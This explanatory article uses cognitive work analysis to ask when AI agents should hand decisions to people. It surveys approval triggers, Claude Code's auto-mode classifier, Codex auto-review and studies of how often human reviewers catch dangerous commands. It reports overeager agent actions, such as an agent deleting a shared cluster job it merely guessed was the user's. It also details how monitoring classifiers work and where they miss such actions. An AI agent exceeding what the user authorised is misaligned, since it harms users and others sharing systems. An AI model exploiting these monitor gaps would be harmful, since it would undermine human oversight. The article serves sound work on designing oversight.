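# Using cognitive work analysis to decide when AI agents should hand decisions to people

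## What is cognitive work analysis, and what is a handoff?

Cognitive work analysis (CWA) is a set of methods for modelling the constraints on a kind of work, regardless of who or what does it. It comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and its founders worked on the safety of nuclear power. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools. Anyone who deploys an agent has to settle which decisions it may take alone and which it should pass to a person. CWA is decades older than such agents, but its founders faced a similar problem. Equipment mostly ran as designed, but people had to step in when something happened that no designer had foreseen.

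### The agent's loop and the handoff

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an agent as a model running in a loop that it directs itself. The model plans, takes a step, reads the result, revises the plan and repeats until it has finished or needs something from a person. Anthropic's developer documentation gives the example of a programmer asking an agent to fix the failing tests for a file of login code. On the first pass, the model requests a test run, which shows three failures. On the second, it requests the contents of the file and its tests. On the third, it edits the file and reruns the tests, and all three pass. The loop ends when the model then replies in plain text with no further request.

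Each request in this example is a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. The model only writes the request. The software around it, which engineers call the harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the text that the model reads on its next pass. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses "harness" for all the software and settings through which a model gets its context, proposes actions and has effects outside itself. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its glossary, where its coding product Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

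A tool call is only a request until the harness runs it, so the harness can let the call through, block it, or hold it until a person answers. If the person refuses, the model receives the refusal as the result of its call and usually tries another way or reports that it cannot continue. This pause does not depend on the model's judgment, because a rule in the harness can hold a call that the model rated as harmless. The model can also stop on its own, and the user can interrupt the loop at any point, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains.

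A handoff is a point where an agent passes a decision to a person. Handoffs take three forms, and all three can occur in an expense claim, which Anthropic uses as an example of an agent's task. Suppose an agent is filing receipts from a business trip and the company's system rejects a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap.

The person may approve an action, such as when the agent has corrected the claim and asks whether to submit it. The handoff is an approval checkpoint if the agent pauses until the person allows or refuses the proposed action or plan. The person may instead choose between options the agent lays out, such as claiming only up to the cap or asking the manager for an exception. Or the person may take over, open the expense system and finish the claim by hand.

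Approving, choosing and taking over demand different things of a person. A person approving a proposal has to judge only that proposal. Choosing means comparing several, but only those the agent listed. A person taking over needs to know enough about the state of the task to continue it partway through.

The three forms of handoff resemble user roles in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025), which classifies agents by what the user still does. In order of increasing agent autonomy, the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Approvals correspond to the approver role. Choices correspond roughly to the consultant, whom the agent asks for expertise and preferences, and takeovers to the collaborator, who can take control at any time. But the scheme gives each agent one level, and a single expense claim can involve all three kinds of handoff within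 ten minutes. To place handoffs well, a designer needs to describe the work in more detail than a single level for the whole agent allows.

### Where cognitive work analysis came from

CWA is one way to get such a description. *Cognitive Work Analysis* (Naikar, 2011), a review by a scientist at Australia's defence research organisation, traces it to Jens Rasmussen's electronics department at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. In the early 1960s, Risø was preparing for nuclear power in Denmark, and Rasmussen's group studied the reliability of reactor equipment. They found that they could make the hardware extremely reliable, but accidents still happened.

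The group studied records of 29 accidents in the nuclear industry and 100 in air transport. Human error accounted for about three quarters of them. The errors arose when workers met unfamiliar situations that designers could not have anticipated or written procedures for. The group concluded that in nearly all the cases, the workers could have coped had they known the actual state of the system. This conclusion deserves some caution, because the right action tends to look more available after an accident than it did at the time. Still, it set the direction of the research, which was to give people a view of the system that remains useful when no procedure applies.

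To learn what such a view should contain, Rasmussen and his colleague Jensen watched six professional technicians find faults in eight types of electronic instrument, thinking aloud as they worked. They recorded 45 cases and analysed 30 in detail. The technicians kept shifting their attention between what the equipment was for and what its parts were physically doing, and between the whole instrument and single components. Their routes differed, but the researchers could plot all of them on the same map of the equipment. The group developed its other models from further field studies in the 1970s. Rasmussen gathered the work into a book in 1986 and, with Pejtersen and Goodstein, another in 1994. Kim Vicente's *Cognitive Work Analysis* followed in 1999, and its division into five phases became the standard one.

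In every phase of cognitive work analysis, analysts look for constraints, which are limits on behaviour that anyone doing the work must respect for the system to perform effectively. Some constraints are physical, such as the limits of what a piece of equipment can do. Others come from the system's purpose: people must not take actions that would defeat it, even when those actions are possible.

The first phase, work domain analysis, models the purposes and physical resources of the system being acted on, independently of any task or worker. Analysts mainly use the abstraction hierarchy, a five-level model that links purposes to objects. Control task analysis then identifies what has to be done and in which situations, using the decision ladder, a model of the steps from noticing a signal to acting on it. Strategies analysis covers the different ways of doing the same activity, since two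 competent people may reach the same diagnosis by different routes. Social organisation and cooperation analysis covers how the work is divided and coordinated among those who do it, and analysts reuse the tools of the earlier phases for it. The last phase, worker competencies analysis, covers human cognitive abilities and limits. It distinguishes between skilled routine, such as steering a car, following a familiar rule, such as stopping at a red light, and reasoning something out, such as how long an unfamiliar journey will take.

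Cognitive work analysis describes the work itself in its first three phases and considers who does what only in the fourth. This order is useful for deciding where to place handoffs, because the description does not assume that a person or an agent does any given job. The fifth phase is harder to apply to work shared with an agent because it describes human cognition, so it applies there to the person who receives the handoff.

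Vicente calls this kind of analysis formative. Descriptive analysis records how people actually do a job, and normative analysis sets out how they should do it. Formative analysis sets out how the job could be done, given its constraints. For expense claims, a descriptive analyst would follow staff around and note their habits, such as saving every receipt until December. A normative analyst would set out the finance department's eight-step procedure. A formative analyst would record that hotels have a nightly cap, each amount needs a receipt, the money comes out of a project's budget, and only a manager can grant an exception. Staff could then follow any sequence of steps that respects those limits, including sequences nobody has tried. Naikar calls the aim designing for adaptation, which means that workers should be free to change how they work as they see fit within those limits.

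The approach suits agents because an agent works out its own steps as it goes. If a designer ties handoffs to the steps of a procedure, the agent may take a different route, but the constraints hold on every route. However, a formative model does not list the steps at which to stop, so someone has to derive them.

### Dividing work between people and machines

Like CWA, function allocation bears on this problem. It means deciding which functions of a system people perform and which machines perform. It has its own literature, which usually starts with a report for American air-traffic planners, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*. In it, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) listed what they judged people and machines each did better. People were better at detecting faint signals, recognising things under changing conditions, improvising, judging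 a new case by past experience and reasoning from particulars to general principles. Machines were better at speed and power, routine work, computation, holding information briefly and then erasing it, and doing several things at once.

The psychologists who wrote the lists qualified them because they could not foresee what machines people would build. An agent that reads photographed receipts and changes its plan after a rejection is already doing work from the human list. If we divide work by ability, we have to redraw the division with every generation of machines, and we have no reason to keep a decision with a person once a machine makes it equally well. There may still be other reasons to keep it with a person, such as that person's responsibility for the money, but they come from the purposes and rules of the work.

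The report's view of monitoring has aged better. Fitts and colleagues argued that people make poor monitors because they grow bored and inattentive over long quiet stretches. They added that a controller who takes over in an emergency must know the traffic picture at that moment and shortly before. They advised reversing the usual arrangement by having machines check people, with exceptions such as the electrical substations that people already monitored.

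Dividing functions into one list for people and another for computers leaves no room for a function they share. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and proposed a ten-level scale, from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it. Near the bottom, the computer works out the options and the person picks one. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves, which is an approval checkpoint. At level 6, it announces the action in time for the person to stop it. At the top, it does the whole job and decides whether to tell anyone. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously readers had taken the levels.

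A machine may do much of one part of a job and little of another, which a single scale can't show. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. For example, a navigation app collects traffic reports (acquiring), estimates how long each route will take (analysing) and recommends one (selecting), but the driver still turns the wheel (carrying out). A driver who checks the app for traffic jams but picks the route herself has automated only the first two stages.

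The degree of automation combines the stages and levels to measure how much of the work is automated. It rises when the level goes up within a stage or when automation reaches later stages. An app that only reports traffic jams has a lower degree than one that picks the route, and a car that drives the route itself has a higher degree than either.

In *An Occupational Safety and Health Perspective on Human in Control and AI*, Niehaus, Hartwig and colleagues (2022) summarise the procedure that Parasuraman and colleagues recommended for deciding how far to automate each stage. The designer picks a level of automation for one stage and considers how it would affect the mental workload, situation awareness and skills of the people involved, and whether they would trust the machine too much. After adjusting the level, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences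 of a wrong decision or action would be, then repeats the procedure for the other stages.

An agent with an approval checkpoint gathers information, analyses it and selects an action before the person sees anything. The person can veto the last stage, carrying out the action, but depends on the agent for the first three. The ten-level scale doesn't capture this, so two checkpoints at the same level can leave the person in very different positions, depending on how much of the agent's information and analysis comes with the request.

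Today's autonomy levels for agents descend from this work, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) acknowledges, and they share its gaps. That framework adopts the five user roles and describes the approver as someone whose approval the agent needs in specified risk scenarios. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the approver as someone the agent needs only when it meets a blocker it cannot resolve alone. The label "approver" therefore doesn't specify when an agent needs a person, and the two rules can lead to different decisions. An agent about to delete a customer database may meet no blocker, and one that lacks a password may pose no particular risk.

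The more common label, "human in the loop", is even vaguer. Vivek Haldar, who writes about building systems around language models, calls it a cop-out and asks whether the person is approving the final result, the steps the agent took, its interpretation of the goal, or the evidence it chose to rely on.

A useful method for placing handoffs has to specify the step at which the agent should hand over a decision, the conditions for doing so, who should receive it, and what information should go with it. Anthropic's example of a harness rule, to flag any expense above a hundred dollars, specifies only a condition and perhaps a step. A full specification for the rejected hotel bill would have the agent stop before resubmitting the claim if the charge is over the cap and no exception is on file. The agent would send the decision to the manager, because the traveller can't waive the cap, and attach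 the receipt, the cap, the amount over it and the traveller's reason for booking that hotel.

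## How do today's agents decide when to stop and ask?

Developers already build triggers, or rules for when to stop and involve a person, into their agents. Coding agents have some of the most detailed triggers because they run commands on a programmer's own computer, where a bad command can delete files or leak a password. Most triggers specify a condition for stopping but provide much less guidance on who should decide and what that person needs to know.

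### The triggers in use

The simplest rule is to ask before every action that changes something. Claude Code followed this rule by default until August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes a default under which every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) needed approval. The designer doesn't have to judge which actions are risky, but the user gets many prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) notes that one request to restructure a program's login code can set off dozens. Users approve 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so they probably don't read each one.

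Lists of allowed and forbidden tools cut the number of prompts. A Claude Code user or administrator can write rules that allow a command, forbid it or force a prompt, and the harness can apply them quickly and consistently. But the rules match the text of a command, and one short command can start a program that does almost anything. Many users write rules broad enough to allow such commands. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. It counted 5% who allowed every command and another 43% who allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive.

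A sandbox limits what a command can reach, for example to one project folder with no network access. The agent works freely inside the sandbox, and the harness prompts the user for approval only when the agent needs to reach something outside it.

Other triggers depend on what the action would do. In *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for how agents contact people, developers flag actions with irreversible side effects, such as deleting a database or transferring funds, and the agent must get approval before taking them. According to *Agent approvals & security*, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, always asks before calling a connected tool if the tool's developer has labelled the call destructive.

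An agent can also stop because it is unsure. *A2H* has a trigger that fires when the agent's confidence in its next action falls below a set level. Wang and colleagues say that Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, supports a similar rule. A confidence trigger can catch an action that looks harmless, such as charging a hotel bill to one of two project budgets.

Some products ask the user to approve a plan before work starts. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a plan, and the harness normally blocks edits until the user approves it. The user can then let the agent proceed in auto mode, review each edit, or send the agent back to planning. Devin, a software-engineering agent, asks for approval of its plan and later for a review of the finished code. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Part of that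 gap may arise because rejecting a plan in Claude Code means "keep planning", and users who choose it may only want a revision. Users also approve a plan without knowing what the agent will discover while carrying it out. For example, a traveller who approves a plan to file all the receipts doesn't yet know that the system will reject the hotel bill.

Finally, the agent can ask for clarification. Claude Code gives the model a tool for asking the user questions, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists it among the actions that no mode approves automatically. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) treats permission and clarification as one kind of checkpoint, a pause for human input. However, a permission request needs the user to approve or reject a proposal, while a clarification request needs them to supply something the agent lacks, such as their preference.

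Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Vijayvargiya and others in which letting agents ask about underspecified programming tasks improved success by up to 74%. But the model has to detect that something is missing before it can ask. Anthropic introduced auto mode to reduce permission prompts, but the mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or a packaged set of instructions relies on them.

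### The combined rule

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a textbook, combines three of these triggers. The agent escalates, or hands off the decision, under this rule:

escalate if *p* < *τ*, or the action is irreversible, or *c* > *B*

Here *p* is the agent's estimated probability of success, *τ* is a threshold, *c* is the cost and *B* is a budget. Any one of the three conditions is enough.

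The first condition needs a sensible threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives one from the labour cost of asking a person and the cost of a mistake. Suppose a manager's check takes $5 of working time and a wrong expense claim costs $100 to put right. If the agent is right with probability *p*, acting alone costs (1 − *p*) × $100 on average, so the agent should ask whenever *p* is below 95%. In general, the threshold is one minus the labour cost divided by the error cost, so it rises as mistakes become more expensive.

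The estimate also has to be calibrated, meaning the agent is right 90% of the time when it reports 90%. An agent whose estimates run ten points too high would report 98% for a claim with an 88% chance of being right. It would go ahead at an expected cost of $12, when asking would have cost $5.

This calculation assumes that the person always gets the answer right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops that assumption for a cheaper model that can ask a stronger one for help. If the stronger model is right with probability *q*, the threshold at the last step of a task is *q* minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of a mistake. The threshold is higher earlier in the task, because finishing the remaining steps also costs money.

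Under this formula, a designer can't set the threshold well without knowing how often reviewers are right. With the same $5 and $100, a reviewer who is right 80% of the time lowers the threshold from 95% to 75%, so an agent that is 85% likely to be right should act alone. A reviewer who approves everything is right only as often as the agent, so asking takes time without improving the decisions.

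To apply the irreversibility condition, someone has to label actions as reversible or irreversible, and the right label can depend on circumstances. For example, resetting a code repository destroys work only if there are unsaved changes. Anthropic therefore shows the repository's current state to the model that reviews such commands. It also checks where code is going before the agent uploads it, because an upload that is routine for a private team repository can be a leak if the repository is public.

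The cost condition needs a running total as well as a price for each action. If the harness only checks each expense against a $100 limit, ten expenses of $90 go through. Some consequences, such as annoying a client, are hard to price. *A2H* uses a simpler limit on effort, where the agent contacts a person when it gets stuck in a loop or exceeds a maximum number of reasoning steps.

Joining the conditions with "or" means the agent can't weigh one against another. It must stop before sending a one-line thank-you email because the email can't be unsent, even if it is sure the email is fine. *CASEL* (2026) instead uses the probability of failure and the severity of the consequences to choose whether to act directly, verify first, run the action in a sandbox or ask a person. Only irreversible actions with a high estimated consequence can go to a person for approval. The evaluation simulates 120,000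 test actions, 14% of them irreversible, and the true consequence of each is known, whereas in an office someone would have to estimate it.

### What products do by default

The broadest survey of these practices is by Wang and colleagues, who reviewed 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins available as of April 2026. They found runtime approval, their term for approval checkpoints, in 5 papers, 15 production systems and 4 plugins. They coded each mechanism on six dimensions:

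| Dimension | Range found |
|---|---|
| What the person approves | A single command, a batch of actions, a plan, a file change or wider access |
| Granularity | Each command, tool call, plan or session, or a level that varies with risk |
| Trigger | Every action, a sandbox boundary, high risk, a dangerous pattern, a user's rule or low confidence |
| Response options | Allow or deny, often with "always allow"; sometimes edit or comment |
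| Measures against fatigue | Remembered approvals, sandboxes, risk screening, plan approval or no prompts at all |
| Information shown | From a bare "allow this action?" to a diff (a line-by-line view of changes) or an expandable summary |

Most production systems ask about single commands, and these prompts tend to show the least. Requests to approve file changes or plans are less common and show more detail, in the form of diffs and written plans. None of the six dimensions covers who should receive the request or what kind of judgment it calls for. The survey relies on public documentation, and one researcher did most of the coding while a second spot-checked it.

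Wang and colleagues found no production system that used a model to judge whether an action matches the user's intent. But Claude Code's auto mode now does this by default, and Codex offers it as an option.

According to OpenAI's June 2026 documentation, Codex can by default edit files and run commands in its working folder, without network access. It asks the user before editing files elsewhere or using the network. The user can instead send eligible requests to Auto-review, a separate agent that assesses their risk. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead if the policy permits them. High-risk actions also need sufficient authorisation from the user, and Auto-review denies critical-risk ones. OpenAI says requests to let the agent operate another application on screen still go to the user.

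*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the remaining 720. Auto-review approved 713 of them and denied 7. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the denied cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

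Wang and colleagues report that, as of April 2026, Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, started in a restricted mode that asked before every action. GitHub Copilot's agent mode asked when an action crossed a sandbox boundary. Microsoft's Agent Framework let reviewers attach comments or changes at a checkpoint. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, has an interrupt function that lets a person approve, edit or reject a tool call. Developers using such a toolkit can pause an agent but still have to decide where.

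### Auto mode in Claude Code

In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic says auto mode is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the harness sorts tool calls into three tiers. Tier 1 covers tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, along with actions the user's narrow rules allow. The harness ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Tier 2 covers edits to files inside the project, which the user can inspect later through version control. Calls in tiers 1 and 2 go ahead without review. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, falls into tier 3 and goes to the classifier.

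The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons through the same material before deciding. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of earlier calls. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to argue for approval.

The classifier has more than twenty default rules for actions to block, such as destroying data, disabling logging or changing resources the agent didn't create. It also checks whether the user authorised the action, and treats whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it. The classifier is designed to block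 this, because the user may have meant a different job and the chosen one could belong to someone else.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help had gone beyond what the user authorised. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the benign actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. With both stages, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of the benign actions, which makes auto mode far less irritating, but it missed 17% of the overeager ones.

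The 17% figure is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The tested classifier also ran on Sonnet 4.6, an older model than the current default, Sonnet 5.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the history of the code on the server. Anthropic hasn't found a fix for these misjudgements that does more good than harm.

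When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer route, though it may also ask the user directly. The harness itself brings in the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. If the agent is running unattended, the harness ends the process instead.

This fallback counts blocks, regardless of what kind of decision was at stake. It would call in the user after three blocked attempts at a minor download, but not after one blocked attempt to delete a production database. It doesn't count actions that should have been blocked but weren't, or decisions that break no rule but depend on the user's priorities, such as removing a slow feature to make a program faster. The fallback is a reasonable way to stop an agent that keeps pursuing a bad course of action, but a nearly arbitrary way to find decisions that need a person.

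### What the triggers leave out

Set against the four parts of a full specification (step, condition, recipient and information), the triggers look like this:

| Trigger | When the agent stops | Condition | Who decides | What they usually see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | Before each change | Any change | The user | The command or edit |
| Tool list | Before a matching call | Name or text of the call | The user | The command |
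| Irreversibility or cost | Before the action | A label, estimate or budget | Usually the user | The command, sometimes with its risk |
| Low confidence | Before the action | An estimate below a threshold | Often unspecified | Often unspecified |
| Plan approval | Before the first edit | A finished plan | The user | The plan |
| Clarification | Whenever the model asks | The model's own judgment | The user | The question |

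Most of these triggers stop the agent only at the last of the four stages, just before it carries out an action. But the decision that needed a person may have come earlier. In the "cancel my job" case, the agent went wrong when it assumed that the closest name was the right job. A user who is then asked to approve deleting a job with a long identification number has little chance of noticing the mistake. If the agent instead listed the two or three likely jobs and asked which one the user meant, the user could make the uncertain choice directly.

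Agents nearly always send their requests to whoever is running them. This works for a programmer working alone, but not for the rejected hotel bill, which has to go to the manager. The request often contains only the proposed command. *A2H* improves on this by requiring the request to include the reason for it, what has happened so far and what the person needs to do, but it doesn't specify which facts a particular decision depends on.

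Some users add their own conditions for when the agent must stop. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies that use auto mode. One turns it off when Claude reviews other teams' code on his behalf, so that he can check each review before it goes out. Another has set it not to approve messages to other people. A third checks every tool call by hand when the agent works on production infrastructure, weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake could be. The engineers chose these stopping points by considering who would bear the consequences and who would have to answer for them. These are Anthropic's own customer stories, so they can't show how common such habits are.

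### Showing consequences and recording evidence

Newer designs try to give the reviewer a better basis for a decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case where the next action looks fine on its own. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and nothing in the approval request shows that the file contains the rows the user wanted to withhold.

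The Cumulative Consent Ledger interface repeats the user's original restriction word for word and shows the exact file and recipient. A sentence above the buttons describes the combined effect of the agent's actions: the attachment comes from raw invoice rows, and sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind that sentence, but still has to compare the effect with the restriction because the interface doesn't label the action as a violation. A separate monitor tracks where each file came from without relying on the agent's account.

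Hossain and colleagues compared four interfaces with 80 volunteers, who each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's restriction and a full chronological log reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth interface, a ledger, presented the same facts as the log but organised them around the action's consequence, and participants approved 24.2% of the unsafe requests.

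Most of the improvement therefore came from giving people more information, and it is uncertain whether organising that information helped further. After statistical adjustment, the ledger did 7.9 percentage points better than the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Compared with a conventional prompt, the ledger increased the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and reduced approval of legitimate requests from 91.7% to 85.8%. It also did no better than the log when a violation depended on several linked steps, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 for each.

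The ledger depends on its monitor to find the consequence. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. The reviewer would get no warning about the violations it missed.

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, address what happens after the person answers. Products usually store an approval as a click or a line in a log, which may not preserve what the reviewer saw. If the file changes afterwards, the old approval might still let it through. In their design, the system saves the decision together with the evidence shown to the reviewer. A separate piece of software, the only one with the password or key for the final action, checks that record before acting. It proceeds only if four conditions hold:

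1. The work passed through the required approval on the path it actually took.
2. The approval falls under the policy version and the record of past decisions that the system fixed at the start.
3. The item is identical to the one the reviewer approved, including any edits the reviewer made.
4. If the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, that reuse or rule meets its own conditions. For a reused decision, for example, the new case must match the old one and the earlier reviewer must still have the authority to decide.

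For the hotel bill, a manager's exception for a $240 charge would not cover a claim that the agent later changed to $260.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design on artificial workflow plans and on 271,035 recorded cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. Their checker accepted the sound plans and rejected those with a missing or wrong approval step. In the translation records, they traced added disagreement with past human decisions to a single rule for skipping review. They haven't compared the system with a working approval process, so its effect on real decisions is unknown.

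Of these designs, Guarded Commits comes closest to the full specification. Each approval step has a place in the workflow, a type of action it protects, a required kind of reviewer and a list of evidence to show. The organisation must fill in these details, so it still has to work out which decisions need an approval step, whose judgment counts and which evidence matters. The design also needs a map of the possible paths before the work begins, but an agent often chooses its next step only after seeing the result of the last.

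## Do people catch errors when a machine asks for approval?

An approval checkpoint prevents a bad action only if the person refuses it. The catch rate is the share of wrong or dangerous proposals that a reviewer refuses. It is hard to measure in everyday use because nobody records which proposals were bad, so researchers usually plant errors. They did this in studies of pilots long before people began approving the actions of language models.

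### Management by consent in the cockpit

Aviation researchers use the term management by consent for automation that proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator agrees. Under management by exception, the automation acts unless the operator objects. These correspond to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

Requiring people to approve a machine's proposal is meant to make them check it. The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) advised that when a computer suggests a single decision, the controller should carry it out by hand or by voice, because this would encourage the controller to review it.

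*Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001) tested how well pilots review what they consent to. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have noticed and stopped.

The conflicts were of two kinds, both defined earlier in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999). In a goal conflict, the clearance itself is wrong. It may break another flight restriction, or it may be impossible to follow, such as an instruction to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the automation does less than the pilot expects, more, or something different when it carries out the clearance. For example, changing the landing runway in a 757's flight computer also deletes the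 altitude restrictions for the descent. If the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to meet those restrictions.

Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and worst when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter say this happened because the displays gave poor feedback about what the automation was doing and the pilots had trouble predicting what it would do next. Pilots of highly automated aircraft tend to check that what they expect is happening, so they have little reason to look for extra actions.

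Trust also mattered. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, as did pilots with low trust in the automation. Too much trust in the automation therefore can't explain all the missed conflicts. A pilot who distrusts the flight computer but doesn't know what it is about to do still has nothing to compare its proposal with.

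The aviation evidence is mixed. Hahn and Hansman (1992), in *Experimental Studies on the Effect of Automation on Pilot Situational Awareness*, compared pilots who programmed clearances into the flight computer by hand with pilots whose computer did it for them. The results suggested that pilots may detect errors better when the programming is automated, perhaps because they are free to think about what the clearance means for the flight. The sample was small, but the explanation is plausible, and it implies that people can type in a command without thinking about it.

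Both kinds of conflict can also occur with agents. An agent that asks to resubmit a hotel bill above the nightly cap has a goal that conflicts with company policy. An agent that deletes the wrong job after a user asks it to "cancel my job" has a reasonable goal but carries it out badly. If developers resemble pilots, they will miss the second kind more often than the first.

### The 1,053-tester study

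Anthropic published the largest experiment on agent approvals in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Each worked in a test environment and answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

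Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, the model that reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Having a person answer every prompt would have added almost no protection beyond the classifier's. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that it missed, or about 5%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, against 937 for the classifier alone. A person who saw only the few hardest cases might do better, but Anthropic didn't test that arrangement.

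The 13.6% catch rate may not hold for developers in general. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed, which probably made them less careful. Each tester met only one planted command, so the experiment can't distinguish people who are reliably careful from people who happened to be looking. The fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different testers who met the command at different points, not from following the same people as they tired. Anthropic also makes the product and used the result to justify changing the product's default.

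Anthropic also did not report how many safe commands each side refused in this experiment, and a reviewer could get a perfect catch rate by refusing everything. But over-blocking is unlikely to explain much of the classifier's lead, because the classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in Anthropic's earlier test.

Software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts on his weblog that automated review is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But he points out that it would still let through 11% of dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He would rather work out how to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

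Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison avoids the experiment's artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

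In the much smaller study by Hossain and colleagues, described earlier, volunteers who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests, about three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. But those volunteers had no other work to do, and half of their 12 requests were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were in the middle of a coding task and saw one dangerous prompt in a session that could include more than 50 safe ones. Everyday use looks more like Anthropic's set-up, so experiments that show people many unsafe requests in quick succession probably overstate how many people will catch at a checkpoint.

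### Fatigue, complacency and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many prompts. Part of it is habituation, the weakening of a response to something repeated. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that earlier research on browser warnings and security dialogues found that repeated exposure can reduce attention. A developer who has approved forty test runs may approve the next one before reading it.

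Complacency is checking a machine less closely because it usually works. It can set in even when approval prompts are rare. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because users see few reasons to check it and then miss the occasional failure.

Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search for information and one's own judgment. A manager with this bias might carefully study the receipts an agent attached to an expense claim but never check whether one is missing. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, describe how this bias can arise when a system gives its recommendation before the person has formed a view.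 The person starts from the machine's conclusion and reasons backwards to see whether it makes sense, which can bias the decision. Some designers ask people to commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Holmberg and colleagues think this helps engagement, but the person still has to make sense of an analysis they took no part in.

These problems need different remedies. Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue but may do little for complacency, because almost all the remaining prompts could still be for safe actions. Better evidence may help a manager who relies on the agent's summary, but not a developer who has stopped reading the prompts.

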